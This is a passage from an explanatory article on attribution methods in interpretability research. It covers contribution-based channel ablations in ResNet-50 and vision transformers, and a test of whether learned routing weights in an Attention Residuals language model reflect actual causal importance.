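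$$\sum_j C_j=\int_0^1\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha=y(x)-y(x').$$

Ablation gives a different result for the same two channels than integrated gradients, which divides the credit between redundant channels. Setting either channel to zero leaves the output at 1, so each has a total effect of zero on its own, but setting both to zero reduces the output to zero.

Completeness guarantees only that the contributions add up to the change in output from a given baseline. If the path starts at $h_1=1$ and $h_2=0$, the output is already 1, and neither channel receives any credit. The contributions of a layer's units also add up to the full change only if everything that reaches the output passes through that layer. Suppose the output is $x+h$, where $x$ rises from 0 to 1 along a shortcut and a unit inside the block computes $h=2x$. The output rises by 3, but the unit contributes only 2, because the other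 1 comes through the shortcut. Melander and colleagues make this point about vision transformers, where removing all the units in one such bypassed layer typically reduced performance by only about 10%. Contributions measured at the block's output include the shortcut, so they add up to the full change.

### Contributions in ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues computed contributions from block outputs throughout ResNet-50 to the score of the network's top prediction, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They summed each channel's contributions over all positions to get one number per channel and image.

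Contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and the contributions became more concentrated with depth. A channel may be active but contribute little, for example when it responds to a texture in the photograph that has no bearing on the predicted class. The contributions also varied in more independent directions in deeper layers.

A channel can raise the score at one position and lower it at another. In early blocks, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones. The two became less correlated in later blocks, so channels acted more consistently for or against the prediction. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels need both positive and negative contributions to remove correlations between neighbouring parts of an image, much as cells in the retina do.

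They then trained sparse autoencoders on the positive contributions to find groups of channels that act together, which they call *modes*. In the middle of the network, these modes matched ImageNet classes more closely than modes found from activations did. Some of this advantage may come from the method itself, because the contributions depend on the gradient of the predicted class's score and so already contain information about which class the network chose.

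The interventions are therefore the more important test. For each class, Melander and colleagues found the mode that matched it best and ablated the channels with the largest weights in that mode. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class but left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced networks that could recognise the chosen class and little else. Selecting channels by contribution worked better than selecting them by activation.

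The ablations became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7, which Melander and colleagues interpret as a possible change in how the network represents meaning. They appear to number the 16 blocks from 0, which would make block 7 the first block of stage 3. The number of channels doubles there and a projection mixes them, so the increase could partly reflect the change in shape. In Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50, however, the addition in that block was the only one after which the class became slightly harder for a probe to read. The two teams may not have used the same trained weights, but the comparison suggests that class-specific channels can become easier to target without the class becoming easier to read overall.

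In a vision transformer, the channels' activity differed even more from their effect on the output. When Melander and colleagues ablated the channels most active for a class in the deeper half of the network, performance fell more on other classes than on that class. Some of those channels apparently lowered the score of the class that activated them.

### When a network displays its own routes

A standard residual network adds every write with a weight of 1, so it has no connection strengths between distant layers to inspect. Some newer transformers do. In a design called Attention Residuals, a layer's input is a weighted average of earlier states,

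$$\sum_i\alpha_i h_i,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1,$$

and the network computes the weights $\alpha_i$ for each input. It is tempting to interpret a large weight as an important connection.

In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) tested this in a 0.6-billion-parameter language model that groups its layers and assigns weights to whole groups. The task was to look up a value in a short list and choose it from four options. Javadov divided the earlier states into four kinds of source, removed one kind at a time, and rescaled the remaining weights so they still added up to 1. The table gives each source's average weight and how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell when that source was removed. It treats the two parts of each transformer layer separately: attention, which combines information from different words, and the MLP, which processes each word's vector on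 its own.

| Source | Weight in attention | Effect of removal | Weight in MLP | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial word vectors | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older groups | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Most recent finished group | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current group | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

The source with the largest weight never had the largest effect. In the MLPs, the initial word vectors had less than half the weight of the current group but five times its effect, and nearly all of that effect was in the first third of the network. The most recent finished group received 9–10% of the weight but had no detectable effect.

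As a control, Javadov loaded an ordinary transformer of the same size into the same software. The software assigned weights by a fixed formula that ignored the input and gave the current group 84% of the weight on average. These weights look like the learned ones on a plot, but they reflect nothing the model learned. Removing any source other than the current group had almost no effect.

The test covers one artificial task, on which the two models answered only 54% and 56% of questions correctly. Removing a source also raises the weights of the others. If three sources have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, removing the first raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output may also change for that reason. As Javadov points out, a source whose removal has no effect may be redundant rather than unused.
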